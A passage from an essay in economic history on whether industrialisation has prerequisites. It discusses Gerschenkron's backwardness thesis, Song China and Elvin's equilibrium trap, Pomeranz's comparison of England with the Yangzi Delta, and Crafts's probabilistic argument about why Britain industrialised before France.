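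*Economic Backwardness and the Characteristics of Development* (Barsby, 1969) lists six predictions that Gerschenkron drew from his cases. The more backward a country was just before its industrial spurt, the faster its manufacturing would grow, the larger its plants and firms would be, and the more it would concentrate on producers' goods, such as machinery, instead of consumer goods. Its consumption would also rise more slowly, special institutions would play a greater part in financing industry, and farming would contribute less to growth.

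Barsby tested only the predictions about manufacturing growth, producers' goods and farm productivity, because there was too little data on plant size and consumption. The sample was six countries that industrialised after England: France, Germany, Denmark, Sweden, Italy and Russia. Barsby ranked them by the date of their spurt, treating a later date as a sign of greater backwardness. A second ranking, based on income per head and the share of workers in farming, was almost the same.

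Barsby compared rankings using Spearman's coefficient, 1 − 6D/(n³ − n), where n is the number of countries and D is the sum of the squared differences between their places in the two rankings. The coefficient is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If two rankings of six countries differ only by a swap of two adjacent places, D is 2 and the coefficient is 0.94. Barsby found a coefficient of 0.94 between the lateness of a country's spurt and the share of producers' goods in its manufacturing when the spurt began.

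Late industrialisers therefore already had relatively large machinery and materials industries before they grew fast. Barsby inferred that they had absorbed foreign technology gradually before the spurt, and noted that Rostow might have said they had met a prerequisite more fully. If so, some of the countries Gerschenkron called backward were better prepared in this respect than the early industrialisers.

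The later countries also began with less manufacturing output per head (a coefficient of −0.89). This suggests a simpler reason for their speed, which is that the same increase is a larger percentage of a smaller base. Ten new factories are a 10 per cent increase for a country with 100, but only 2.5 per cent for a country with 400. Gerschenkron thought late countries also grew faster because they could install better technology, but a sample of six is too small to separate the two explanations.

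Italy shows that the prediction about speed was open to interpretation. Its industry grew by 6.7 per cent a year between 1896 and 1908, which Gerschenkron considered slow for such a backward country. He blamed the government for favouring textiles and iron over engineering. He also thought that Italy had built its railways too early, in the 1880s, so that they created no demand for industry during the spurt. Rostow had counted transport among the preconditions for take-off, but in Gerschenkron's account Italy grew more slowly because it had met this precondition before its spurt. Both of Gerschenkron's explanations are plausible, but he needed them only because growth was slower than he expected.

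His prediction about finance is easier to check. He expected firms to finance their own spurt in an advanced country, banks to finance it in a moderately backward one, and the state to finance it in a very backward one, with banks taking over later. Banks should therefore matter most in the middle group. *Backwardness and the Role of Banking in Nineteenth-Century European Industrialization* (Good, 1973) tested this by comparing bank assets with gross national product (GNP) in eight countries.

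| Country | Start of spurt | Yearly growth of the ratio (%) | Bank assets at start (% of GNP) | Twenty years later (% of GNP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 1783 | 2.4 | 18 | 30 |
| France | 1829 | 2.0 | 6 | 9 |
| Belgium | 1833 | 4.8 | 6 | 16 |
| Germany | 1850 | 6.3 | 5 | 16 |
| Denmark | 1870 | 1.1 | 30 | 37 |
| Sweden | 1880 | 2.0 | 49 | 74 |
| Russia | 1884 | 1.3 | 18 | 23 |
| Italy | 1896 | 2.5 | 22 | 35 |

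The ratio grew as predicted except in France, but its size does not fit the prediction. France, Belgium and Germany, where banks should have mattered most, had the smallest banking sectors both at the start and after twenty years. Good suggests that banking spread gradually across Europe and reached the later countries well before they began to grow rapidly. German banks may have expanded quickly because industry suddenly needed them, in which case their growth was partly an effect of the spurt.

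Good also suggests that German banks, however small, may have mattered because they gave firms good guidance, which would save Gerschenkron's argument. The growth rates are compatible with this, but Good acknowledges that a full test would need direct evidence about who made the entrepreneurial decisions in each country.

### A necessary institution and a necessary function

Gerschenkron's cases show that no single source of finance was a prerequisite for industrialisation. British firms relied largely on private capital and their own profits, German firms on banks and Russian firms on the state. In Mackie's terms, each source could have been part of a different sufficient package. The economic historian Richard Sylla similarly concludes from Fohlin's *Mobilizing Money* that countries with different financial systems had similar growth outcomes.

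Somebody may still have to mobilise the capital. Peščanik's *Some Theory* describes a model by the economist Paul Krugman that helps to explain why. Suppose a worker using traditional methods makes one unit of a good and earns a wage of 1, so the good sells for 1. A modern factory needs F workers before it can produce anything, plus c workers for each unit, and it pays a higher wage, w. If it sells Q units, its revenue is Q and its costs are w(F + cQ). If wc is less than 1, it makes a profit when Q exceeds wF/(1 − wc).

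If F is 100, c is 0.5 and w is 1.2, the factory has to sell more than 300 units to make a profit. An investor who expects to sell 200 would lose 40, and so will not build. But if many investors build factories at once, their workers may buy enough of one another's goods for each factory to sell 400 units and make a profit of 40. Entrepreneurs, banks or a government could start this process by paying the fixed costs. A factory could also succeed without the others if foreign customers raised its sales above 300.

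The model gives a reason to think that the function matters more than the institution that performs it. It also shows that a claim about the function should state how much of it is required. "Industrialisation requires capital" is true of every country with factories, since somebody paid for them. The claim could turn out to be false if it specified how much long-term credit a steel industry of a given size requires within ten years. The claim that AI needs data should also specify an amount, now that developers can use synthetic data in place of human data.

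Without such a quantity, a historian can look at any country that industrialised, find its most prominent institution and call it the substitute. Gerschenkron accused Rostow of circular reasoning, but this leaves his own theory open to a similar charge. St John adds that we cannot call something a substitute unless we know what the original did in Britain, and historians still disagree about that. St John also doubts that large plants substituted for scarce entrepreneurs, because large plants need more entrepreneurial skill than small ones.

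Substitutes can have prerequisites of their own. Witte could direct money to industry because the Russian state was able to tax its people, borrow abroad and run a network of bank branches. The government also had to want industrial growth. According to *Imperial Russia Was Doing Fine Without the Soviets*, Gerschenkron thought it had tried to block development before the Crimean War to protect its own stability. Rostow called an effective central state an almost universal precondition. The Russian case supports him on this point, though it counts against other items on his list.

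### Austria and Bulgaria

Gerschenkron did study countries where substitution failed, in an essay on Bulgaria and a book of lectures on Austria, *An Economic Spurt That Failed*. *Some Theory* traces the failures he described to finance or policy. But Fishlow (2003) notes in *Alexander Gerschenkron* that Austria never became a central part of the theory. This matters because Gerschenkron had ranked Austria between Germany and Italy in backwardness, and both of those countries had spurts, so its degree of backwardness cannot explain why Austria did not.

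A failed policy might explain it, if people could have recognised the failure without knowing how the economy turned out. Witte's programme also had serious weaknesses. Poor taxpayers and landed nobles opposed it, political connections influenced who received loans, and it lasted only about a decade. If Russian industry had stagnated in the 1890s, historians could easily have blamed any of these.

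The statistical tests do not help with such cases. Good left Austria out because the idea of a spurt did not apply to it. This was reasonable in a study of what banks did during spurts, but it meant that every country in the sample had succeeded. Ranking countries by the date of their spurt also excludes those that never had one. Barsby's other measure, based on income and farming, would be a better starting point because researchers could calculate it for Austria and Bulgaria in, say, 1880, whatever happened to them afterwards.

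A fair test would choose countries by their backwardness at a fixed date and record what each lacked. It would then measure investment in industry from all sources, including firms' own profits, and set a threshold before looking at growth. If Austria mobilised as much capital as Germany, relative to its size, and still had no spurt, capital was not sufficient. If Bulgaria mobilised much less, its failure would fit the claim that capital was necessary, although Bulgaria may have lacked other things too. Only a country that had a spurt with investment below the threshold would refute that claim. France comes closest in Good's table, with bank assets of 9 per cent of GNP after twenty years, but the table does not include French firms' reinvested profits.

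## China: many of the conditions without an industrial revolution

China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) is harder for a defender of prerequisites to explain than Austria or Bulgaria, which had no great spurt but also lacked several of the advantages that historians credit for Britain's industrialisation. Lin (1995), in *The Needham Puzzle*, argues that by the fourteenth century China had almost every element that historians usually count as a major cause of the Industrial Revolution. China did not have an industrial revolution then or in the next five hundred years.

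### What Song China had

According to Lin, by about 300 BC most Chinese land was privately owned, workers could move fairly freely and markets functioned well. Under the Song dynasty, farmers added Champa rice, a fast-ripening, drought-tolerant variety from Indochina that let them harvest two or even three crops a year. Canals, rivers and roads linked village fairs to a national market, and merchants sold local kinds of paper and cloth across the country. Printers produced books, and the government issued paper money. In the thirteenth century, craftsmen adapted a water-powered reeling machine to spin hemp, and Europeans had nothing more advanced until about 1700.

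China also made a great deal of iron, but historians disagree about how much. Robert Hartwell estimated in *A Revolution in the Chinese Iron and Coal Industries* (1962) that output in 1078 was at least 75,000 tons and perhaps twice that. He took two recorded sets of iron receipts to be one-tenth taxes on different parts of the industry, so he multiplied each by ten. This gave about 38,000 tons for works under official regulation, including a small allowance for missing records, and 37,000 tons for private works. He added that untaxed producers, such as mints, shipyards and illegal smelters, might have doubled the total.

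Most of the estimate comes from the multiplication by ten. Earlier writers had assumed that the receipts were the whole output. Hartwell had some evidence against this assumption. In one place, the receipts for 1078 came to 206 tons, but officials in 1084 expected to obtain 2,340. The historian Liu Sen instead added up the iron that the government bought or used for coins, which came to about 13,500 tons in 1078. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2018), in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, adopt this figure. Wagner (2001), in *Blast Furnaces in Song–Yuan China*, finds a later estimate by Hartwell of 125,000 tons credible but calls the method behind it "seriously flawed". Asia for Educators' *Song Dynasty China*, a teaching page, gives the 125,000 tons without mentioning the dispute.

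Lin uses the figure of 150,000 tons, which makes Chinese iron output per head five or six times Europe's. Liu's figure would make it only about half of Europe's. Liu's method seems to leave out iron that private customers bought, so the truth probably lies somewhere in between, but it is uncertain whether large-scale iron production belongs on the list of conditions China met.

The use of coal is better established. Wagner cites a poem of about 1079 by Su Shi, describing the stinking blast of a coal-burning furnace. Radiocarbon dating also points to coal, because it makes three iron objects from the Song and the following dynasty appear 11,500 to 13,800 years old. Coal is so old that it has no radiocarbon left, so iron that absorbs carbon from it looks far older than it is. Wagner cautions that founders may have used coal only to remelt the iron, but considers it very likely that the large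 blast furnaces burned coal too. Abraham Darby was the first person in the West to make a commercial success of smelting iron with coal, in England in 1709.

The Song economy also grew, though people did not become much richer. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that total output more than tripled between 980 and 1120, but population grew just as fast. Income per head was $840 in 980 and $833 in 1120, after a temporary peak of about $1,000 around 1020. (These are 1990 international dollars, which adjust for differences in prices between countries and periods.) The margins of error are wide, and a 20 per cent error in the farmland figures would change the estimate of Song output by 14 per cent. But an error of that size is too small to hide a rise like Britain's between 1800 and 1850, when income per head grew by 44 per cent.

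Conquest explains part of what happened next. In 1078 two neighbouring prefectures in the north supplied three-quarters of the iron that producers delivered to the state under quotas. The Jurchen conquered north China in 1126, and the Mongols later took the rest of the country. By Lin's figures, China's population fell from 121 million in 1109 to 60 million in 1391. Yet large-scale ironmaking continued under the Jurchen, who had more than fifty smelting sites around a single mine in the far north-east. Invention also did not regain its earlier pace when peace returned under the Ming dynasty after 1368.

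### Elvin's high-level equilibrium trap

The historian Mark Elvin thought the Chinese economy had got stuck because it was so well developed. He rejected several simpler explanations, including a lack of capital, restricted markets and a shortage of entrepreneurs. *The High-level Equilibrium Trap*, a critical essay on his theory, reconstructs the model he proposed instead.

Suppose farmland is fixed and farmers know a fixed set of techniques, which they can combine in better or worse ways. Each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before, and the population grows as long as there is food for more people. To illustrate, suppose output is A√L, where L is the number of workers and A measures how well they combine their techniques, and each worker needs 1 unit to live. If A is 10, the population grows until there are 100 workers, who produce the 100 units they need to live and no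 surplus.

If farmers then find a better combination and A rises to 12, the same 100 workers produce 120 units, leaving a surplus of 20. But the population grows again until 144 workers produce 144 units and the surplus is gone. Farmers can repeat this until they reach the best combination their techniques allow. If that combination gives an A of 12, the country is now at Elvin's high-level equilibrium. It farms with great skill, supports as many people as it can, and has no surplus to invest.

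The essay's main objection is that this model assumes what Elvin wanted to explain. It takes the set of techniques as fixed, so it cannot explain why nobody invented new ones. A better seed or a cheap pump would raise the limit whenever it appeared. Elvin therefore needed other reasons why invention slowed, and he offered several.

One explanation was that invention costs money and the surplus had disappeared. The economist Kang Chao replied that the population would stop growing long before the surplus ran out. Once an extra worker produces less than he eats, other people have to give up food to keep him alive, and Chao thought that no society redistributes on that scale. In the example, with A at 12, this point comes at 36 workers, who produce 72 units and need only half of them. Estimates for China also suggest a large surplus. Victor Lippit put the potential surplus at roughly 30 per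 cent of rural output, and Lin cites 31 per cent of national product for 1933. Both are well above the 10 per cent that Rostow thought a take-off required, so a shortage of savings is unlikely to have been the obstacle.

Elvin also argued that a crowded country had no need for labour-saving machines. Lin tests this with Chao's figures for farmland per head, measured in mu, each about a fifteenth of a hectare. Around 1100, at the end of the great burst of invention, each person had 5.5 mu. By the 1390s, after the population had halved, each had 8.7. Labour was now scarcer relative to land, so farmers should have wanted labour-saving tools more, yet few new ones appeared. This is strong evidence that overcrowding did not cause the slowdown after the twelfth century. It is weak evidence about later periods, because farmland per head had fallen to 3.3 mu by the 1770s.

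Elvin's argument about the cotton trade is the hardest to reconcile with lists of prerequisites, because it treats good markets, which appear on most such lists, as an obstacle to industrialisation. Chinese markets worked so well that merchants could buy yarn and cloth from millions of peasant families, and so had no reason to take charge of production and learn how to improve it. The families, who spun and wove in their spare time, had neither the money nor the education to develop machines. Elvin made a similar point about transport: Chinese boats were so cheap that in the early twentieth century railways could not compete with them on many routes. But according to the essay, canals between Liverpool and Manchester remained cheaper than the railway for half a century after it opened in the 1830s, and Britain still went on building railways.

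### Needham's question and Lin's answer

Joseph Needham, who led a vast study of Chinese science, asked why China had once been so far ahead of other civilisations and why it had lost that lead. He blamed a bureaucracy that arose to maintain irrigation works and kept merchants weak. In Europe, he argued, the decay of feudalism made way for capitalism and modern science. The historian Roy Bin Wong says that Needham studied Chinese politics and society far less thoroughly than Chinese science.

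Lin starts by modelling invention as trial and error. Each farmer or craftsman who tries a small change draws one result from a range of possible results, and a new technique succeeds if it beats the best one so far. More people make more trials, which helped China, whose population was about twice Europe's until around 1300. But each success makes the next one harder. If the range of possible results never changes, the hundredth trial has a 1 in 100 chance of beating all the earlier ones, and the thousandth has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Doubling the total number of trials then adds only about 0.7 improvements on average. Under these conditions, a large population can produce rapid early progress but cannot sustain it.

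Experiments speed up invention, because an inventor can make as many trials in a year as thousands of farmers make in their lifetimes. Lin argues that experiments alone would have given Europe one burst of invention and then a slowdown, much as in Song China. In his account, invention continued because science kept raising the whole range of results that trials could produce. Mokyr gives a similar explanation for why British growth lasted.

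Lin then has to explain why modern science did not develop in China, and he blames the civil service examinations. Government service was the most honoured career, so able people studied for the examinations and had little reason to learn mathematics or experimental methods. Lin doubts that merchants were as weak as Needham thought, since gentry families owned large businesses and, after 1451, rich people could buy offices and even degrees. He also rejects Wen-yuan Qian's view that a single official ideology stifled new ideas, because the philosopher Wang Yangming challenged that ideology in the early sixteenth century and his followers founded hundreds of academies, even though the court banned his teaching three times.

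The examinations were fully established under the Song, so they were in place both during the burst of invention and after it. This is compatible with Lin's theory, in which they did little harm while inventions came from practical experience and a great deal of harm once inventions came from science. But Lin concedes that scholars still dispute whether science contributed much to the Industrial Revolution in the eighteenth century, though he says its influence was clear by the middle of the nineteenth. His theory is therefore better at explaining why growth continued after 1850 than why England rather than China built cotton mills in the 1770s.

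### England and the Yangzi Delta

In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz compared England with the Yangzi Delta, the rich region around Suzhou, rather than with all of China, which was much larger than any European country. O'Brien's *Was the British Industrial Revolution a Conjuncture in Global Economic History?* quotes his starting question, "Why wasn't England the Yangzi Delta?" Pomeranz argued that the two regions had reached similar living standards and were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre. England escaped this shortage because it had coal close to its industrial areas, and because enslaved workers in the Americas grew cotton and sugar that would otherwise have required land in Europe. The Delta had no comparable colonies, and China's large coalfields were far to the north.

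Song ironworkers had burned coal from nearby mines, so China had coal and the skill to use it. But Pomeranz argues that in the eighteenth century the coal was far from the region that needed it most.

Pomeranz originally argued that the two regions were level as late as 1800. This date can be checked against the estimates of income per head that Broadberry and colleagues assembled, shown in the table in 1990 international dollars.

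| Year | China | Britain | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1090 | 862 | 723 | – |
| 1400 | 991 | 1,045 | 958 |
| 1500 | 852 | 1,068 | 1,141 |
| 1600 | 859 | 1,077 | 1,825 |
| 1700 | 1,089 | 1,563 | 1,849 |
| 1750 | 749 | 1,710 | 1,877 |
| 1800 | 654 | 2,080 | 1,974 |
| 1850 | 600 | 2,997 | 2,397 |

China as a whole was richer than Britain in 1090 and slightly poorer by 1400. The only estimate for the Yangzi Delta is from the 1820s, when its income was about 75 per cent above the Chinese average. If the ratio was the same earlier, the Delta was level with the Netherlands in 1700, but the Dutch were more than 40 per cent ahead by 1750 and 83 per cent ahead by 1770. That assumption is weak, but the Delta's income would have had to be two and a half times the Chinese average to match the Dutch in 1750. Pomeranz has since accepted that the gap opened between 1700 and 1750.

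That was before steam engines or American cotton mattered much, so neither is likely to have opened the gap. Coal and colonies may well explain why Britain kept growing after 1800, when a shortage of spare land might otherwise have slowed it down.

Much of the gap came from a fall in Chinese income. Between 1700 and 1800 British income per head rose by a third, while Chinese income per head fell by 40 per cent. If Chinese income had stayed at its 1700 level, it would have been 52 per cent of Britain's in 1800 instead of 31 per cent. Broadberry and colleagues trace the fall to a population that grew faster than farmland and crop yields. This is close to what Elvin described, but it happened some four centuries after the slowdown in invention he wanted to explain.

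Few people doubt that China was poor by the early nineteenth century. Broadberry and colleagues point out that a historian who denies that incomes fell under the Qing dynasty must therefore accept that Song and Ming China were also poor, and that Europe had been ahead since the Middle Ages.

### Growth that fades

In *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, Goldstone (2002) argues that many economies before the Industrial Revolution had "efflorescences", periods in which population, living standards, towns and technology advanced together before the growth faded. He says historians have been wrong to treat pre-industrial economies as nearly static. His examples include medieval Europe, Golden Age Holland and Qing China.

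The Dutch case fits well. Income per head in the Netherlands rose by a factor of 2.7 between 1348 and 1600, from $674 to $1,825, and then by only 8 per cent over the next two hundred years. O'Brien finds the case for calling the Netherlands the first modern economy convincing, although Britain was the first country to industrialise. Dutch incomes stayed near their 1600 level, and Britain did not overtake the Netherlands until the second half of the eighteenth century.

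Qing China is a doubtful example because, on the estimates above, its population rose while its living standards fell. Song China had new technology and a growing population, but no lasting rise in income.

These differences affect what a theory of industrialisation has to explain. Dutch incomes had risen for two and a half centuries, so the theory has to explain why growth stopped there but continued in Britain. Lin takes the same view of Chinese technology. He thinks the general failure of invention to speed up matters more than the failure to develop the hemp-spinning machine further. But Song incomes had never risen for long, so there was little growth in income per head to sustain. The extra output fed more people instead. An explanation of why Dutch growth ended would therefore not explain why Song inventions left the average person no richer.

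Goldstone's view also affects how far back to look for causes. The sociologist Joseph Bryant objected that a society could not suddenly become modern around 1800 without a long period of preparation. Goldstone replied that large changes do not have to grow out of earlier large changes. Mackie's account of triggers supports the logic of this reply, but only evidence can show whether a small trigger was enough in Britain. A long series of earlier efflorescences makes this more plausible but does not prove it.

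### Adding the missing condition

Historians have usually responded to the Chinese case by adding conditions to the list. Needham added a strong merchant class, Qian added rival states, Lin added training in science, and Pomeranz added colonies and well-placed coal. In *Rapid Invention, Slow Industrialization, and the Absent Entrepreneur in Medieval China*, Lowrey and Baumol (2013) add effective incentives for innovative entrepreneurs.

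All of these explanations could be right, but China differed from Britain in so many ways that anyone who looks for a missing condition will find one. Confirming that the condition mattered requires evidence beyond the comparison used to find it.

A new condition is a discovery when it has consequences that people can check elsewhere. Elvin's shortage of land had such consequences, although the evidence went against it. Historians can measure farmland per head without knowing about inventions, and the theory implied that labour-saving invention should have revived when land became plentiful. Pomeranz's argument could also be checked. He committed himself to a date and changed it after other people produced figures.

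The claim that China had too few entrepreneurs because incentives were weak is harder to test. If the evidence for weak incentives is that few people turned inventions into businesses, the explanation is circular. Lowrey and Baumol would need separate evidence that incentives were weaker in China than in Britain, such as records from both countries of what officials and merchants earned or how often the state seized successful firms. Separate evidence could also support Lin's theory, for instance if districts where young men had little chance of passing the examinations produced more mathematicians.

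The Dutch had powerful merchants, rival neighbours, colonies and scientists as good as any in Europe, but their growth still levelled off, so most of the conditions that historians added to explain China don't explain the Netherlands. Coal might, since the Dutch relied heavily on peat and mined little coal of their own. Historians could also add a separate missing condition for the Dutch, and another for every later failure, until the list fitted every known case. To learn anything from that list, they would have to test it, without adding to it, on a country they hadn't used to compile it.

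## Britain before France: what one case can show

Historians found many of the items on the British list by comparing Britain with France, the leading power on the Continent. The French historian François Crouzet expected a systematic comparison to bring out what was peculiar to England and might therefore have caused its industrial revolution. Tom Kemp attributed the difference to the Continent's traditional farming structures. Hagen attributed it to personality, believing that the British were "inwardly different". Melvin Kranzberg thought Britain had a slight advantage in every kind of factor he considered, from technology to culture.

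In *Industrial Revolution in England and France*, Crafts (1975) argued that no comparison of this kind could explain why England was first. The first industrial revolution happened only once, so its happening in England does not show that English conditions were better, let alone which of them mattered. Mokyr has called the 1977 version influential and only partly tongue in cheek.

### One observation

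Crafts began by narrowing the question to why Hargreaves's spinning jenny and Richard Arkwright's water frame, which spun yarn with rollers, were invented in England and not in France. Historians commonly gave cotton the leading role in starting the industrial revolution, and Ralph Davis had named these two inventions as the decisive ones. The narrower question assumes that France would have had the first industrial revolution if French inventors had made the two machines first.

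Historians could answer the question if they had a general law that an industrial revolution follows whenever certain conditions hold. Crafts thought Rostow's stages were a bold but unsuccessful attempt at such a law, and knew of no better one.

The alternative is statistical. A researcher could try to explain the date of the decisive inventions, Y, with a regression:

Y = a + b₁X₁ + … + bₙXₙ + e

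Each X is a condition, such as the size of the market, and its b measures how much that condition brings the date forward or puts it back. The error term, e, covers everything else. Estimating the b's takes more cases than there are conditions, but here there is only one case, and a line of any slope can be drawn through a single point. Adding the countries that industrialised in the nineteenth century would not help much, because there are few of them, they were imitating Britain, and their advantages tended to occur together.

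Crafts still found the equation useful as a way of thinking. Some of the b's might have the opposite sign from the one historians expect, so a feature they count as an advantage because England had it may have held England back. The error term also means that the same conditions could have led to the inventions in 1740 or in 1790.

Most economic historians would accept an error term as an admission of ignorance, meaning that other conditions settled the matter but nobody has found them yet. Crafts took seriously the possibility that some of the variation is real chance, in which case conditions would still matter because they would change the odds. Davis had considered the same idea, but remarked that economic historians instinctively recoil from it. Which view is right makes little difference to the inference from one case. If the undiscovered condition was something about Hargreaves's private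 life, the outcome had a cause, but not one that made the English economy superior.

A football match is a simpler example. In the 1932–33 FA Cup, third-division Walsall beat Arsenal, one of the strongest teams in England, 2–0. The result does not show that Walsall would have won most matches in a long series. A good journalist could still explain how they won that afternoon, and Crafts thought historians of the industrial revolution should aim for that kind of account.

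The example is persuasive because people know how Arsenal did in their other matches. There was only one first industrialisation, so evidence about whether Britain or France was the stronger candidate has to come from what the two economies were like beforehand.

### How different the two economies were

Crafts reproduced a set of estimates that Rostow had published in 1975.

| | France 1700 | France 1780 | Britain 1700 | Britain 1780 |
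|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (millions) | 19.2 | 25.6 | 6.9 | 9.0 |
| Urban population (millions) | 3.3 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Foreign trade (£ million) | 9 | 22 | 13 | 23 |
| Iron output (thousand tons) | 22 | 135 | 15 | 60 |
| Cotton consumption (million lb) | 0.5 | 11 | 1.1 | 7.4 |
| Farm output (1700 = 100) | 100 | 155 | 100 | 126 |
| Industrial output (1700 = 100) | 100 | 454 | 100 | 197 |
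| Total output (1700 = 100) | 100 | 169 | 100 | 167 |
| Income per head (1700 = 100) | 100 | 127 | 100 | 129 |

Income per head grew at almost the same rate in Britain and France. In 1780 France made more than twice as much iron as Britain and used about 50 per cent more cotton. Rostow admitted to "some ambiguity" about why Britain took off first.

France compares less well per head. In 1780 the average Briton used nearly twice as much cotton as the average French person, and Britain had about three times as much foreign trade per head. Whether totals or averages matter more depends on the theory. If being first with an invention depends on how many people are looking for it, France had the advantage, with nearly three times as many people. If invention depends on how commercial a society is, Britain looks better placed.

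The rise in French industrial output is the most striking figure in the table and probably the least reliable. If farming and industry had made up the whole economy, the French indices would imply that industry produced about 5 per cent of output in 1700, while the British indices would imply 58 per cent. Trade and services complicate this calculation, but such a large gap suggests that the two indices do not measure the same thing.

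Crafts also cites direct evidence about invention from the historian S. T. McCloy, who found that France granted more patents than England in the first half of the eighteenth century, even though French law probably made patents a less complete record of invention there. McCloy also described at least two occasions, in the 1740s and 1750s, when French inventors came very close to Hargreaves's machine. These are the best evidence in the paper, because they show that people in France were working on the right problem and were capable of solving it.

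Historians who thought France less inventive often pointed to its slower progress after 1780. Crafts objected that by then Britain already had the decisive inventions, that many later British innovations may have followed from them, and that France was catching up during wartime. France's progress after Britain took the lead is therefore poor evidence of its earlier chances of industrialising first.

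### A race between two countries

Suppose that in any year before the decisive inventions, there is a 2 per cent chance that someone in Britain makes them and a 3 per cent chance that someone in France does. In 100 such years we would expect about two British successes and three French ones, so Britain would come first about 40 per cent of the time, even though France is the favourite. In general, if the yearly chances are b for Britain and f for France, and both are small, Britain comes first with a probability of about b/(b + f).

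A fixed yearly chance of invention is a simplification, but it captures how uncertain the search was. British ironmasters began looking in the 1730s for a way to make wrought iron with mineral fuel. They had every incentive to find one, but it took them half a century, according to the historian David Landes, whom Crafts quotes.

Now suppose a historian knows that one country had the 3 per cent chance and the other the 2 per cent chance, but not which was which, and considers the two possibilities equally likely. Britain wins 60 per cent of the time if it was the favourite and 40 per cent of the time if it was not. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability that Britain was the favourite, given that it won:

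(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

The historian's confidence that Britain was the favourite rises from 50 to 60 per cent. Someone who had been 60 per cent confident that France was the favourite would end up undecided.

Crafts wrote that the result allows no inference at all about the earlier probabilities, which is a little too strong. A British win is some evidence for a British advantage, and it would be good evidence if one country had been far ahead. If the favourite would have won nine races out of ten, the same calculation gives a 90 per cent chance that Britain was the favourite. But a historian would need other grounds for believing the race was so unequal, and the French patents and near misses suggest it was not.

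### Why the eighteenth century?

Crafts thought historians had confused the question of why the industrial revolution began in England with the question of why it began in the eighteenth century. The example shows how different the answers can be. If the two countries have a combined chance of about 5 per cent a year, the probability that at least one of them makes the inventions within a century is over 99 per cent. A well-informed observer in 1700 could have been nearly certain that the inventions would come by 1800, while having little idea where. The decade would also be hard to predict, because the wait would be less than 14 years half the time but more than 45 years one time in ten.

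Rostow similarly thought that if Britain had not taken off first, another European country or the United States would have done so before long, probably also with cotton.

The date of the inventions is better evidence about conditions than which country came first, because every year without the inventions is an observation, while the winner is only one. If the combined chance had already been 5 per cent a year in 1500, the probability of reaching 1700 without the inventions would have been about 1 in 25,000. The chance must therefore have been much lower for most of that time, and something raised it.

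The chance of inventing a spinning machine could have risen without new materials or new science. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Crafts also draws on, noted that some discoveries could have come generations earlier because their main ingredients had long been available. The jenny was simple enough to be one of them. Growing demand for yarn may have led more people to look for a spinning machine, and that could have happened in both Britain and France.

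### Early luck and later wins

By 1830 Britain led in many industries besides cotton, including papermaking, engineering and chemicals. In *Editor's Introduction*, Mokyr compares these successes to coin tosses. One head needs no explanation, but dozens in a row are a reason to check whether the coin is fair.

The comparison is strong evidence that Britain was the favourite if the successes were independent. In the example, each British win multiplies by 1.5 the odds that Britain was the favourite. Ten independent wins would raise even odds to 58 to 1, or a probability of 98 per cent.

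But Crafts had argued that making one decisive invention could greatly raise a country's chances of making the next. Suppose that whichever country wins the first race has a 90 per cent chance of winning each later one. Nine more British wins are then equally likely whether Britain was the favourite in the first race or merely lucky, so the probability that it was the favourite stays at 60 per cent. In that case, Britain could have been far ahead of France in 1790 without having had better prospects in 1740.

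Mokyr accepts that everything depends on how closely the successes were linked. Some links are clear. Samuel Crompton combined the jenny and the water frame into a better spinning machine, the mule, in 1779, and more cotton cloth meant more work for makers of bleach. It is harder to see how the jenny would have helped British papermakers. Britain was not always first, either. French inventors flew the first hot-air balloon in 1783 and in 1804 produced the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards, though neither had nearly the economic effect of cotton spinning.

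Landes objected to this idea in a 1994 lecture. In Mokyr's summary, Landes insisted that big processes need big causes, and thought it unrealistic that small initial differences could grow into an ever-wider gap. Mokyr replies that positive feedback can produce such a gap. A better machine lowers prices, which increases sales. Larger sales let producers learn more and spread their costs, which lowers prices again. Two similar countries can end up far apart if one enters this loop first.

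The reply still leaves room for part of Landes's argument, because such feedback is not available everywhere. Song craftsmen had a water-powered spinning machine, but no such feedback began. Mokyr suggests, in what he calls a speculative idea, that the economy first had to change so that each advance encouraged others. That change would be a big cause, even if an accident then decided which country benefited first.

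Rostow replied in 1978 that historians could still look for factors that had made an early industrial revolution more likely in Britain than in France. Crafts had not ruled this out. He had proposed asking what made the probability high in eighteenth-century England, and asking the same about France. He objected to using the fact that Britain industrialised first as evidence that a factor had helped. Other evidence might come from units smaller than countries. Mokyr describes Sidney Pollard's proposal to compare industrial regions, for example Lancashire and the West Riding of Yorkshire with southern Belgium and northern France. This would give researchers more cases, although neighbouring regions copy one another and so are not fully independent.

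### What Crafts conceded in 1995

Crafts (1995), in *Exogenous or Endogenous Growth?*, took a position between chance and national advantage as explanations for Britain's lead. He used Mokyr's distinction between macroinventions, which are radical departures such as mechanical spinning, and microinventions, the many small improvements that make them profitable. Crafts argued that macroinventions were central to British development and that economists should treat them as shocks from outside the economic system. He still found the timing hard to explain, but he accepted that economists using modern growth theory would easily identify a higher potential for growth in eighteenth-century Britain than in France.

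This gives up part of his 1975 argument, in which he considered Britain's superiority unproven. It also weakens the counterfactual he began with, because the country that makes an invention may not be the one that profits from it. Suppose French inventors come first 60 per cent of the time, but in half of those cases British manufacturers improve the machine and build an industry around it sooner. Adding the 40 per cent of cases in which British inventors come first, Britain has the first industrial revolution 70 per cent of the time. British advantages in skill or capital could have mattered a great deal in building the industry, even if the invention itself was largely luck.

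### Running history a thousand times

Crafts imagined a simulation that would run the eighteenth century many times for each country and produce a range of dates for the decisive inventions. Three decades later, Voigtländer and Voth built a related model in *Why England?* (2006). They estimated each country's chances from its conditions in 1700, so their comparison does not directly use the fact that Britain came first.

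In the model, people first buy the food they need to survive and spend a growing share of any further income on manufactured goods, so manufacturing grows as incomes rise. Manufacturing also produces machines, and a greater variety of machines makes farms and workshops more productive, which raises incomes again. Population growth works against this by spreading land and machines over more people. In England, population growth slowed in hard times because people married later and had fewer children.

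Voigtländer and Voth ran the model 1,000 times for each country, simulating 150 years each time, with the weather as the source of chance. In the English simulations, 60 per cent of any departure from a normal harvest carries over into the next year, and a new random shock, typically about 7.5 per cent, is added. A run of good harvests leaves people with money for manufactured goods, and the resulting investment in machines has effects that outlast the good weather.

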